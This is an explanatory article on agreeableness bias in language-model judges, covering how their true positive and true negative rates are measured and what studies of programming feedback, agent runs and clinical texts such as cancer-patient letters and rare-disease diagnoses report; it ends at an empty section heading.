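# Agreeableness bias in language-model judges and the detection of hallucinations in clinical dialogue

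## What is an LLM judge, and what does it mean for one to be too agreeable?

An LLM judge is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that grades the output of another model. In medicine, that output may be a chatbot's reply to a patient, a visit note drafted from a recorded consultation, or a summary of a hospital record. A judge is too agreeable when it accepts nearly all of the good output but also much of the bad. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, named this pattern agreeableness bias after testing 14 models as judges of programming feedback. In medicine, the errors that such a judge accepts can reach a patient.

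### Why developers use models to grade models

Clinicians set the standard for judging medical text, but they are slow and expensive. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 doctors to check 450 consultation notes that a model had written. Two doctors reviewed each of the 12,999 sentences in the notes. They also checked 49,590 sentences of transcript for anything important that the notes had left out. A senior clinician with over 20 years of experience settled disagreements. The notes came from 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, and each experiment needed its own round of reading. The main difficulty is that a developer who changes the system has to pay for the review again.

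An LLM judge can score text much faster than a physician can. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), physicians took about 10 minutes to score each summary on a nine-part rubric, while OpenAI's GPT-o3-mini took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents. At those rates, scoring 1,000 summaries would take physicians 167 hours, while the model would take six hours and cost 50 dollars. Older automatic measures are cheaper still, but they mostly count the words that a text shares with a reference answer, so they can give credit to "take ibuprofen" when the reference answer is "do not take ibuprofen".

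The term "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a study that used GPT-4 and other models of that time to grade general chat assistants. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 healthcare studies that used the method: 7 from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. The most common judge was GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, so much of the published evidence is about judges far less capable than the best current models.

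LLM judges are only roughly consistent, though supporters also expect consistency from them. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* lists the uniform application of fixed criteria among the advantages over physician-only review. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) ran six open-weight judges (models that a hospital can download and run itself) several times on the same German patient letters, changing only the random seed. Verdicts on the same item differed between runs 6.5% to 10.3% of the time on average, depending on the judge.

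### What a judge receives and what it returns

A judge receives a prompt containing the text to be graded and the criteria for grading it. It usually also needs the source material. Croxford and colleagues gave their judge the patient's notes, the summary and the rubric, the same material the physicians had. Some designs add a reference answer, which is a correct answer the judge can compare the text with. The judge then returns a verdict, often with a written explanation. Pakull and colleagues distinguish three formats.

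- **Score.** The judge sees one text and one criterion, for instance whether a radiology summary is succinct, and returns a grade, often from 1 to 5. Errors here make a system look better or worse than it is.
- **Comparison.** The judge sees two texts, such as two discharge summaries for the same patient, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Errors can lead a developer to choose the wrong model.
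- **Pass or fail.** The judge sees one text and the definition of a violation ("Does the section contain an error?") and returns yes or no. Errors let harmful text through or raise false alarms.

Agreeableness bias is a property of pass-or-fail verdicts. Choosing a cut-off turns a score into such a verdict. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) applied a cut-off to the scores of a judge that rated the severity of errors from 1 to 10. If scores are not converted into verdicts, the broader term is leniency, which means that the judge rates output higher than experts do. Asking a judge to compare two answers reveals little about agreeableness bias or leniency, because the judge can correctly pick the better answer when both are dangerous.

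### Hallucinations and omissions

Clinical studies use "hallucination" for two different failures, one of which is a statement without support in the conversation or the patient's record. Asgari and colleagues labelled a sentence this way when the transcript held no evidence for it. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* applied a similar rule with GPT-4o as the judge, which split each nursing note into single claims and looked for each one in the transcript. Unsupported statements that only add to the source are harder to prove wrong than those that contradict it. *CuraView* (2026), a system that checks text against electronic health records, gives the example of an appendectomy that never took place. Nothing in the record rules out the operation, so a checker can only notice that nothing supports it.

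The other failure is a statement that contradicts medical knowledge, whatever the patient said. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, use a definition wide enough for both, "any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content". *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases* likewise counts a recommendation as hallucinated if it conflicts with clinical guidelines or with the facts of the case. (General research on language models has its own terms. *Towards Reliable Medical Question Answering* (2024) describes "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the source, and "extrinsic" ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. It files medical falsehood separately, under "fact inconsistency".)

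Both failures occur in practice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, experts reviewed 1,469 responses from a system for African primary care and found hallucinated content in 50 of them, or 3.4%. One response stated that the patient had no signs of dehydration, although the clinician's note did not mention hydration. Another flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although that level is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

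An omission is clinically needed information that an answer leaves out. It can do harm even if every sentence in the answer is true. Hussain and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tells a person with thoughts of self-harm to talk to a trusted friend, but doesn't provide a crisis line, advice about emergency services or a referral. Omissions can also outnumber hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues counted 191 hallucinated sentences and 1,712 omissions. Of these, 84 hallucinations and 286 omissions were major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

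An invented exchange shows all three failures. A woman tells a clinic's chatbot that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, that her knee has ached since yesterday, and that her stools have been black for two days. She asks which painkiller she can take. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen, saying that she has tolerated it well in the past and that it does not raise the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin. The conversation does not support the first claim, because she never mentioned taking ibuprofen. The second claim is medically false. The answer also leaves out the most urgent point, that black stools can mean bleeding in the gut and that she needs medical care at once.

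A judge needs the conversation to catch the invented history. It needs medical knowledge, or a reference answer that supplies that knowledge, to catch the false reassurance. To catch the missing warning, it has to work out what a good answer would have contained. A method that only checks the claims present in a text, like the nursing study's, cannot catch a missing warning.

### Counting a judge's errors

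Measuring a judge means comparing its verdicts with those of experts on the same answers. Suppose that a chatbot has produced 1,000 answers and that experts consider 75 of them wrong. This share, 7.5%, is the error prevalence. The judge accepts 96% of the valid answers and rejects 25% of the wrong ones. These are round figures based on Jain and colleagues, whose judges ranged from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they serve here as an illustration, not as an estimate for medicine. Each answer then falls into one of four cells (the counts are rounded):

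| | Experts: valid | Experts: wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Judge accepts** | 888 (true positives) | 56 (false acceptances) | 944 |
| **Judge rejects** | 37 (false rejections) | 19 (true negatives) | 56 |
| **Total** | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means "valid". The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid answers that the judge accepts, which is 96% (888 of 925). The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, which is 25% (19 of 75). The false acceptance rate is 1 minus the TNR, or 75%. A judge has agreeableness bias when its TPR is high and its TNR is low.

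This judge accepts 56 of the 75 wrong answers, yet its usual summary figures look good. It agrees with the experts on 907 of the 1,000 answers, an accuracy of 90.7%. It marks 94.4% of the answers as valid, when 92.5% are. That estimate is only 1.9 points too high because the two kinds of error partly cancel. The judge also rejects 37 valid answers, and only the difference between 56 and 37 affects the total.

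Accuracy hides the failure because it is a weighted average. If *p* is the error prevalence, then

accuracy = (1 − *p*) × TPR + *p* × TNR.

With *p* at 7.5%, the judge's performance on wrong answers determines less than a tenth of its accuracy. If its TNR fell from 25% to zero, accuracy would drop by only 1.9 points, to 88.8%. A judge that accepted every answer without reading it would score 92.5%, higher than the judge in the example.

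Cohen's kappa is a common correction for this. It measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if they kept their overall acceptance rates but assigned verdicts at random. The judge accepts 94.4% of answers and the experts accept 92.5%, so by chance both would accept 87.3% of the time (0.944 × 0.925) and both would reject 0.4% of the time (0.056 × 0.075), for a total of 87.7%. The observed agreement is 90.7%, so kappa is (0.907 − 0.877) / (1 − 0.877), or about 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If half of the answers had been wrong and the judge had erred equally often on correct and wrong answers, the same 90.7% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.81.

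A low kappa shows that a judge is weak, but not whether it accepts too many bad answers or rejects too many good ones. Kappa also depends on how common hallucinations are in the answers being judged. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. With the same TPR of 96% and TNR of 25%, the judge in the example would be 95.0% accurate at the lower rate, with a kappa of 0.11, and 52.3% accurate at the higher rate, with a kappa of 0.17. Studies therefore need to report TPR and TNR separately.

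Medical studies of hallucination detection often reverse these terms, making "hallucinated" the positive class. Their recall, the share of hallucinations that the detector finds, is then the TNR as defined above. For example, Hussain and colleagues count 87 hallucinated responses as the positives among 4,418 chatbot responses. One detection method they tested, SAC3, had a recall of 0%. In a set like theirs, a detector that never flagged anything would be right 98% of the time.

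A high TNR is not enough either. Pakull and colleagues asked six judges to find errors in letters to cancer patients. The judges caught between 13% (MedGemma, a medical model from Google) and 90% (a large Qwen model from Alibaba) of the clinically harmful errors. But the setup that caught 90% also raised many false alarms, so it had the lowest chance-corrected agreement with the experts.

All of these rates are calculated by taking the experts' verdict as the truth, but experts disagree. Hussain and colleagues compared 55 individual annotators with their dataset's consensus labels, using the F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct and is 1 for a perfect rater. The average was 0.54, and licensed mental health providers scored 0.43. A judge's TNR on subtle errors therefore depends partly on how the panel reached its labels.

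### How agreeableness differs from other biases

Agreeableness bias is easily confused with sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with its user's opinions, but an agreeable judge passes wrong answers even when nobody has expressed an opinion about them. A judge with self-preference favours text written by itself or a related model. Position bias makes the verdict depend on which of two texts comes first, and length bias favours the longer text. Any of these may make a judge more lenient, but agreeableness bias can appear without them, as when a judge grades a single short answer by an unrelated model.

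## How was the bias first measured?

A year before Jain and colleagues named the bias, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues measured which way judges err on trivia questions in *Judging the Judges* (2024). They chose trivia because people rarely disagree about which answers are correct. Three human graders matched their own majority verdict 98.5% of the time. Nine models answered the same 400 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with known answers. Eleven language models, including GPT-4 Turbo and several of Meta's Llama models, then graded the responses. Each judge saw the question, the accepted answers and the response, and returned one word, "correct" or "incorrect".

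### A model of leniency with two probabilities

Thakur and colleagues describe a judge with two numbers. With probability P_c, the judge applies the grading criterion properly and reaches the right verdict. In the remaining cases its verdict has nothing to do with the answer, and it returns "correct" with probability P_+, like a weighted coin. A valid answer can therefore pass through proper grading or through a lucky toss, and a wrong answer can fail in the same two ways:

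TPR = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P_+

TNR = P_c + (1 − P_c) × (1 − P_+)

Anyone who knows a judge's TPR and TNR can work backwards:

P_c = TPR + TNR − 1

P_+ = (1 − TNR) / (1 − P_c)

A P_+ of 0.5 means the judge favors neither verdict, and a higher value means it is lenient. Ten of the eleven judges had values between 0.69 (GPT-4 Turbo) and 0.99 (Llama2-70B). The other, JudgeLM-7B, a small model trained specifically for judging, had a value of 0.19.

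P_+ covers only the cases in which the criterion failed, so a judge can have a high P_+ and still accept few wrong answers if P_c is also high. The last two columns below are calculated from the published values using the formulas above.

| Judge | P_c | P_+ | Implied TPR | Implied TNR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 96% | 91% |
| Llama3-70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 99% | 88% |
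| Llama2-70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 99.7% | 66% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.38 | 0.87 | 92% | 46% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 74% | 94% |

The JudgeLM row is doubtful. A judge with those rates would have accepted about 54% of all the responses, but according to the scores in the same paper, JudgeLM accepted about 75% on average, compared with 70% for the human graders. One of the published figures is probably wrong, so JudgeLM is not a reliable example of a strict judge.

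The model also describes the errors without explaining them. It turns two rates into two probabilities, so almost any judge that does better than chance will fit it. But the errors did not look random. GPT-4 Turbo was given the full answer in every case. In a sample of responses from one Llama model, it rejected 98% of those that named a wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were incomplete, such as a list of the Tudor monarchs that gives "Edward" and "Mary" without their numbers.

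### The Python feedback study

Jain and colleagues chose a task with too many possible right answers for an answer key. A model had to repair a faulty Python program and explain the mistakes in comments tied to line numbers. The study used 366 programs that school students had written for 69 assignments. Fourteen models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek wrote feedback, and the same 14 then judged all of it, including their own, giving roughly 193,000 verdicts.

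Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the 14 models. Labels for GPT-4 already existed, and labelling the other five sets took about 200 person-hours. The experts considered 453 of the 5,973 comments invalid, or about 7.5%. Of these, 362 were incorrect suggestions and 91 were hallucinations, which here means comments about code that the student's program did not contain. The labels measure only correctness, so a comment that was true but unnecessary still counted as valid.

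The judges received the assignment, the student's code, the repaired code, the comments and the test results. The prompt's instructions were to find the mistakes themselves, compare them with the repairs, and only then label each comment with a reason.

Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments and rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. A judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% has a P_c of 0.21 and a P_+ of 0.95, so it behaves as if it applies the criterion to about a fifth of the comments and accepts nearly all the rest. GPT-4 Turbo had a P_c of 0.87 on trivia when it was given the answers.

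Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception to both of these rates, with the highest TNR (53.5%) and the lowest TPR (83.8%), although *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, a summary by AICET, the research group behind the study, gives the rates as true of all 14 models. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers with 75 wrong ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates would catch 40 of the wrong answers instead of 19, but they would also reject 150 valid answers instead of 37. About four in five of its rejections would be mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro told good comments from bad ones better than a typical judge (its P_c works out at 0.37), but a developer who used it would have to recheck many valid answers.

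Jain and colleagues also compared each judge's TNR with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and found that highly rated models could still have a poor TNR.

The study also reports that a single judge could misstate a model's quality by as much as 17.6 percentage points. That error was an underestimate, for feedback written by Alibaba's Qwen Coder Plus. Experts considered 92.8% of the feedback valid, while the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. Leniency could not have produced an error that large, because even a judge that accepted all the feedback would have overestimated its quality by only 7.2 points, the share that experts considered invalid.

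All 14 judges missed the same 26% of invalid comments according to the paper's text, or 29% according to a figure caption, which is roughly 120 to 130 comments. They unanimously caught only 2%. If 14 judges with a TNR of 25% made their mistakes independently, all of them would miss a given invalid comment less than 2% of the time. The judges evidently tended to miss the same comments, which limits what voting among them can achieve.

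### How far the result reaches

The study covers only comments on short Python programs, not medicine. Jain and colleagues think that low TNRs probably occur in other domains, but they leave testing this to future work. Checking a comment on a short program differs from checking a medical answer because the judge can trace what the code does and see which tests fail. It isn't obvious whether this makes the Python task easier or harder for a model.

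The rates are also based on few invalid comments, ranging from 40 in the Claude 3 Opus set to 123 in the GPT-4 set. If a judge identifies 10 of 40, its true negative rate (TNR) is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 40%. Pooling the six labelled sets narrows the interval considerably, but adding judges does not, because they all graded the same comments.

Two features of the set-up may have affected the rates. First, 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, mostly because a judge had answered in the wrong format or had not reproduced the comment it was grading. Repairs reduced this to 3.5%. Second, the prompt described the comments as the work of a teaching assistant, and the worked example in the appendix shows a comment that should be labelled "valid". Although the prompt warned that comments might be invalid, a judge might be more sceptical of feedback from an unnamed source.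 The study reports no comparison of prompts.

Finally, the newest judges in the study date from mid-2025.

### A test on conversations

In a conversation, an error may only show when a reader compares one turn with an earlier one. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied such errors in a food and drink ordering agent built by their own company, Lumivate. A program generated test conversations with a Singapore coffee brand's agent, each with five to nine customer turns in English or Mandarin. A built-in judge, which the authors identify only as the model in production at the time, marked each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. For comparison, a human analyst read the full transcripts along with the agent's actions.

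In the first batch, the automated check caught two of the nine recurring faults that the analyst found, or 22% (confidence interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, it passed every one, while human review confirmed 23 defects. Most of the missed faults involved several turns. In one test, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. Whether the agent's reply is safe depends on what the customer added to the cart earlier.

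These figures do not measure the judge, though they look like very low TNRs, because the check that passed all 100 conversations was a release gate. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not reply or broke a fixed rule, and it did not use the judge's marks. Zhang and colleagues later reviewed the judge's notes on 220 conversations and found a suspected bug in 125 of them, although the gate had failed none of the 220. Of those 125 notes, 114 concerned the cart or the confirmation of the order, and the judge had filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice" because its form had no category for such faults.

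The judge may even have flagged too many conversations. It wrote a bug note on 57% of its 220, while two annotators who independently read 80 of the conversations marked 15 (19%) and 9 (11%) as defective. The samples may not be fully comparable, and nobody checked the notes against human labels, so the judge's TPR and TNR remain unknown. The study does show that a judge's objection has no effect if the grading form has no place for it or if whoever decides on the release ignores the form.

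### Judges released in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the Python study with judges released in 2026. The closest substitute is *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested 27 models as judges of computer-using agents, programs that operate websites and desktop software for a user. A judge read the record of a run and decided whether the agent had completed its task. Three people labelled each of the 1,019 runs, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The set contains 579 failed runs, more negatives than all six labelled Python sets combined.

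Sun and colleagues also built a harder subset of 284 runs, mostly runs on which the annotators had disagreed. About 70% of these runs failed, and the records of many failed runs read like those of completed tasks. The table gives the results for six of the judges, two of which (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had also judged the Python feedback.

| Judge | Released | TPR, all runs | TNR, all runs | TPR, hard runs | TNR, hard runs |
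| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 95.5% | 74.0% | 90.7% | 30.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 87.3% | 87.0% | 62.8% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |

The best judges of 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, no longer show agreeableness bias on this task. They wrongly accept and wrongly reject at similar rates, even on the hard runs. A stricter threshold doesn't fully explain the improvement, because P_c on the hard runs rises from 0.08 for GPT-4o to 0.40 for Claude Opus 4.8. But Claude Opus 4.8 still accepts three in ten of the hard failures, and it achieves that rate by rejecting three in ten of the hard successes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also from 2026, still shows the bias. Wrongly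 accepting an unfinished task was the most common error for all 27 judges.

GPT-4o's TNR was 69% in one set of runs and 17% in the other, with the same prompt; only the difficulty of the runs differed. A TNR therefore depends on both the judge and the errors it is given, so the 25% from the Python study can't be used as an estimate for medicine.

Judges that receive the correct answer do much better overall. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten judges, most of them released in 2026, the correct answers to 600 difficult exam questions and asked them to grade another model's responses. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy. False acceptances made up 81.3% of their errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one. The choice of model mattered even more. On items where nearly all the judges agreed, every error by Gemini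 3.7 Flash was a false acceptance, while GPT-5.5 made none. These results need some caution because the correct verdict for most items was whatever at least 90% of the judge set-ups had agreed on, so an error that nearly all of them shared would have counted as correct.

The share of errors that are false acceptances also depends on how many wrong answers there were to accept, so it differs from a false acceptance rate. For the three best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026), this share was 60% to 65%. Such counts can be misleading. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of legal research agents, the chosen judge, GPT-5.4, was about 1.6 times as likely to accept a wrong item as to reject a valid one, although it looked mildly strict because it made about 1.3 false rejections for every false acceptance. The experts had passed 67.7% of the material, so there was about twice as much valid work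 to reject as wrong work to accept. The Claude and Gemini judges in the same test made more than three false rejections for every false acceptance, and they remain strict after adjusting for this imbalance.

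## How often do judges pass written clinical answers that experts marked as wrong?

In medicine, published false acceptance rates range from 7% to 100%. The highest come from small models released in 2024 and early 2025, but the rate also depends on the kind of error. One judge rejected most wrong diagnoses but approved nearly all of the weak reasoning. Some studies measured only how judges treat bad answers, so they don't establish the other half of agreeableness bias, a high rate of accepting correct answers (TPR).

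### Rare diseases with the clues removed

One way to measure false acceptance is to start from answers that experts have already marked as wrong. For *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026), clinicians prepared five versions of each of 40 published reports of rare diseases. The first was the complete report, and the second left out only the name of the disease. The other three removed the strongest clue, then the two strongest, and finally most of the details that pointed to the diagnosis, such as the patient's age or the timing of the symptoms. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, diagnosed all 200 versions and wrote out their reasoning.

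Two licensed physicians and two senior interns, working in pairs, scored the 400 outputs on seven criteria, including the precision of the diagnosis, the quality of the differential (the alternative diagnoses that an answer considers) and the clarity of the writing. Each of the 5,600 scores was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Removing clues from the reports produced many errors. GPT-4o-mini correctly diagnosed 95% of the complete reports, but only 32.5% of the versions with the fewest clues.

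From these scores, Ajmal M. and colleagues collected 142 failures, which are outputs that experts had scored 0.25 or below. Four judges graded them. Each judge received the case, the rubric, the complete output and the correct diagnosis, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as approval. The confidence intervals below are calculated from the published counts.

| Judge | Failures approved | Approval rate | 95% confidence interval |
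| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 of 142 | 47.9% | 40% to 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 80 of 141 | 56.7% | 48% to 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 126 of 142 | 88.7% | 82% to 93% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 of 138 | 100% | 97% to 100% |

The totals differ because two judges returned a few unusable scores. GPT-4o-mini's rate is uncertain by about 8 points either way, and its difference from the DeepSeek model's rate could be due to chance. The real uncertainty is larger, because the intervals treat the failures as independent although they come from only 40 cases.

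These rates are high for a task that looks easy, since the judges had the correct diagnosis and the failure set left out borderline outputs. Whenever a judge approved an answer, its score was at least half the scale above the experts' score. In one case, a newborn had pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B mentioned this possibility in its reasoning but answered duodenal atresia, a blockage in the first part of the small intestine. The experts gave the diagnosis a 0, while automated judges gave it a 1.

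The 142 failures include low scores on all seven criteria, not just wrong diagnoses. An output with the right diagnosis could be included because it considered too few alternatives or was badly written. An appendix shows that approval rates vary widely by criterion. GPT-4o-mini approved only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses, but 97.0% of the failures in differential reasoning. Its overall rate of 47.9% therefore depends on the mix of failures and is a poor estimate of how often it accepts a wrong diagnosis. The DeepSeek model approved fewer of the failures in differential reasoning (33.3%), but it approved every failure of communication.

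The reference answer may explain part of GPT-4o-mini's pattern. A judge given the correct diagnosis only has to compare it with the one in the output, but it needs its own medical knowledge to identify the alternatives a good answer would have considered. The Llama model also had the correct diagnosis in its prompt, yet it approved 81.0% of the wrong ones.

### Why an approval rate needs a TPR beside it

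Ajmal M. and colleagues do not report how often the judges approved outputs that the experts considered good. Without that figure, the approval rates cannot establish agreeableness bias. The Llama model approved 88.7% of the outputs in the failure set. If it approves 99% of good outputs, that would be agreeableness bias, and its approvals would carry a little information. If it also approves 88.7% of good outputs, it passes nearly everything regardless of quality, and its approvals carry no information.

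P_c (TPR + TNR − 1) depends heavily on the missing TPR. GPT-4o-mini's TNR on this set is 52.1%. With a TPR of 95%, its P_c would be 0.47, which is weak but usable. With a TPR of 48%, its P_c would be about zero, no better than chance. Even without the TPR, the approval rate for wrong answers sets an upper limit, since P_c cannot exceed the TNR. That limit is 0.11 for the Llama model and zero for HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, so HuatuoGPT-o1-8B's approval of outputs like these is no evidence that they are correct, whatever its TPR.

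Both rates can be worked out for a newer judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large model from 2026. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026), it graded four smaller models' free-text answers to exam questions, with access to the official answers. Medical experts graded the same answers. The study excluded unclear questions and one annotator whose labels disagreed with the others', which left 743 answers. The experts accepted 220 and the judge accepted 270, with a kappa of 0.649 between them.

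Those three figures imply that the judge accepted about 83 of the 523 wrong answers (16%) and rejected about 33 of the 220 right ones (15%). Its TPR of 85% and TNR of 84% show no agreeableness bias. It still overstated the pass rate, at 36% instead of 30%, because there were more than twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

The contrast with CLExEval is large, but newer models are only one possible reason. Exam answers may also be easier to judge, because an exam question usually has a short official answer that largely determines whether a response is correct, while a diagnostic argument can contain many kinds of error that can't be detected from the correct diagnosis alone. Even on exam answers, the judge had trouble with errors outside the main point. A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements and found, among other patterns, answers with mistakes in unnecessary details or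 medical terms that do not exist.

### Harmful errors in letters to cancer patients

Pakull and colleagues tested judges on everyday hospital documents, all from one German university hospital. Their audit covers four sets of texts that clinicians had already rated:

- 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports
- 97 summaries of nursing documentation
- 35 pairs of discharge summaries, each with one written by a person and one by a model
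- 710 sections of letters that explain a tumour board's recommendations to patients

The six judges were open-weight models from 2025 with 24 to 235 billion parameters. The audit excluded closed models such as GPT and Claude because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside servers. Varying the prompts and using a jury had mixed results.

The audit's only pass-or-fail test used the letters. Two oncologists independently read every section, and the audit cautiously counted a section as harmful if either found a major or critical error. No judge received a corrected version of the letter.

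Of the six judges, MedGemma passed the highest share of the harmful sections, at 87% (confidence interval 78% to 92%), and the large Qwen model passed the lowest, at 10% (5% to 18%). Medical training did not make MedGemma a stricter judge, though it was also one of the smallest models.

The audit doesn't state how many sound sections the Qwen model wrongly flagged, but its other figures allow an estimate. The model's agreement with the oncologists was 0.517 on AC1, a measure that resembles Cohen's kappa but is more reliable when one category is rare. If this figure and the model's 90% recall use the same expert labels, the model wrongly flagged about a third of the sound sections, and this estimate hardly depends on how many sections were harmful. The model therefore has a high TNR and a TPR of only about two-thirds, the reverse of agreeableness bias. A hospital that used it would still miss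 one harmful section in ten, and its staff would have to recheck about a third of the sound ones.

A version of the same Qwen model that reasons at length before answering raised fewer false alarms per correct flag, but with the same prompt it caught only 62% of the harmful errors. Because it flagged answers less readily, it missed more than a quarter of the errors it might otherwise have caught.

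### Scores that are too generous

The judges scored the summaries from 1 to 5, so the results show leniency rather than false acceptance. Pakull and colleagues selected gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, because its scores were among the closest to the clinicians'. Its scores still differed from the clinicians' in 57.2% of cases.

On "accurate", the criterion that comes closest to measuring whether a summary contains false statements, the judge's errors were mostly scores that were too high. On the report summaries, the share that it overrated exceeded the share that it underrated by 63.8 percentage points, and its scores were 0.66 points too high on average. On the nursing summaries, the difference between the two shares was 28.9 percentage points. Agreement among the clinicians on the report summaries was almost perfect, so noise in their ratings is unlikely to explain why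 the judge scored those summaries higher than they did.

However, gpt-oss-120b rated the nursing summaries as less thorough than the clinicians did in a net 69.1% of cases. Averaging over all criteria would make the judge look better calibrated than it is, because its harsh scores for thoroughness would offset its generous ones for accuracy. A generous score also does not prove that the judge missed an error, since a judge that gives a 5 where clinicians give a 4 may just use the scale differently.

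Pakull and colleagues also report that judges diverged most from the clinicians on texts where the clinicians were unanimous. This is partly due to their measure, which compares the spread of the judge's scores with the spread of the clinicians' scores. If all four clinicians give a 4, a judge's 5 lies outside their range, but if they give 3, 4, 4 and 5, the same 5 matches one of them. When error was measured as distance from the clinicians' median, the judges' errors were slightly smaller on texts with more agreement. The result therefore shows that judges also err on texts where clinicians agree, but not that they do worse there.

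### Uncertain predictions and invented histories

Some answers are wrong because they are noncommittal. In *Rethinking Correctness for Uncertainty Estimation in Clinical Prediction with Vision–Language Models*, Zhu, Liang and Zhu (2026) had models make predictions from health records, such as which of six diseases a patient would be diagnosed with in the next year. For one of the three tasks, predicting where a patient would go after the emergency department, the models also received images of the heart's electrical activity. Two annotators with experience in clinical AI research labelled 450 predictions, 229 as right and 221 as wrong.

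The judge was Gemma-4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. It received the question and the permitted answers, with no indication of which was correct. It matched each free-text prediction to one or more of the permitted answers, and a program then compared the result with the correct answer.

The judge rejected none of the right predictions and accepted 16 of the 221 wrong ones (7%). All 16 were among the 30 that the annotators had classed as invalid or uncertain, so its false acceptance rate was 53% for those (confidence interval 36% to 70%) and zero for the other 191. The judge had apparently turned vague answers into definite ones, some of which happened to be correct. A simple exact-match program accepted no wrong predictions and rejected only four right ones.

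These results measure label matching more than medical judgement, because neither the judge nor the annotators reassessed the patient's record. But the pattern would also matter in a chatbot evaluation, because a judge that treats a vague reply as a clear recommendation gives the chatbot credit for advice the patient never received.

Checking summaries for hallucinations is different because it requires comparison with a long source text. Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, tested this on the Russian-language records of 30 patients in Moscow who had had an abdominal CT scan. Six models each summarised every record for the radiologist, producing 180 summaries. Groups of three radiologists agreed on a rating for each summary, and six open-weight judges with 20 to 33 billion parameters rated the same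 summaries.

The judges agreed only weakly with the radiologists on whether a summary contained hallucinations. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.37 and 0.55, depending on the judge and the prompt. For relevance, the best judge reached 0.76. Each W here compares only two sets of ratings, one judge's and the radiologists'. With two sets, a value of 0.5 normally means that they are unrelated, so a developer may have learned almost nothing from the judges' verdicts on hallucinations. This assumes the usual correction for ties, which are unavoidable when every rating is yes or no.

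W measures agreement, so it doesn't show whether the judges missed errors or flagged correct statements. The published examples include both. One summary added alcohol abuse to the history of a heavy smoker, and the judge found nothing wrong. In another case, the judge rejected a chest X-ray dated 4 April 2025 as invented, although it was in the patient's record. Borisov and colleagues advise against using such judges to look for hallucinations in complex medical texts.

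### What known failures show that an average does not

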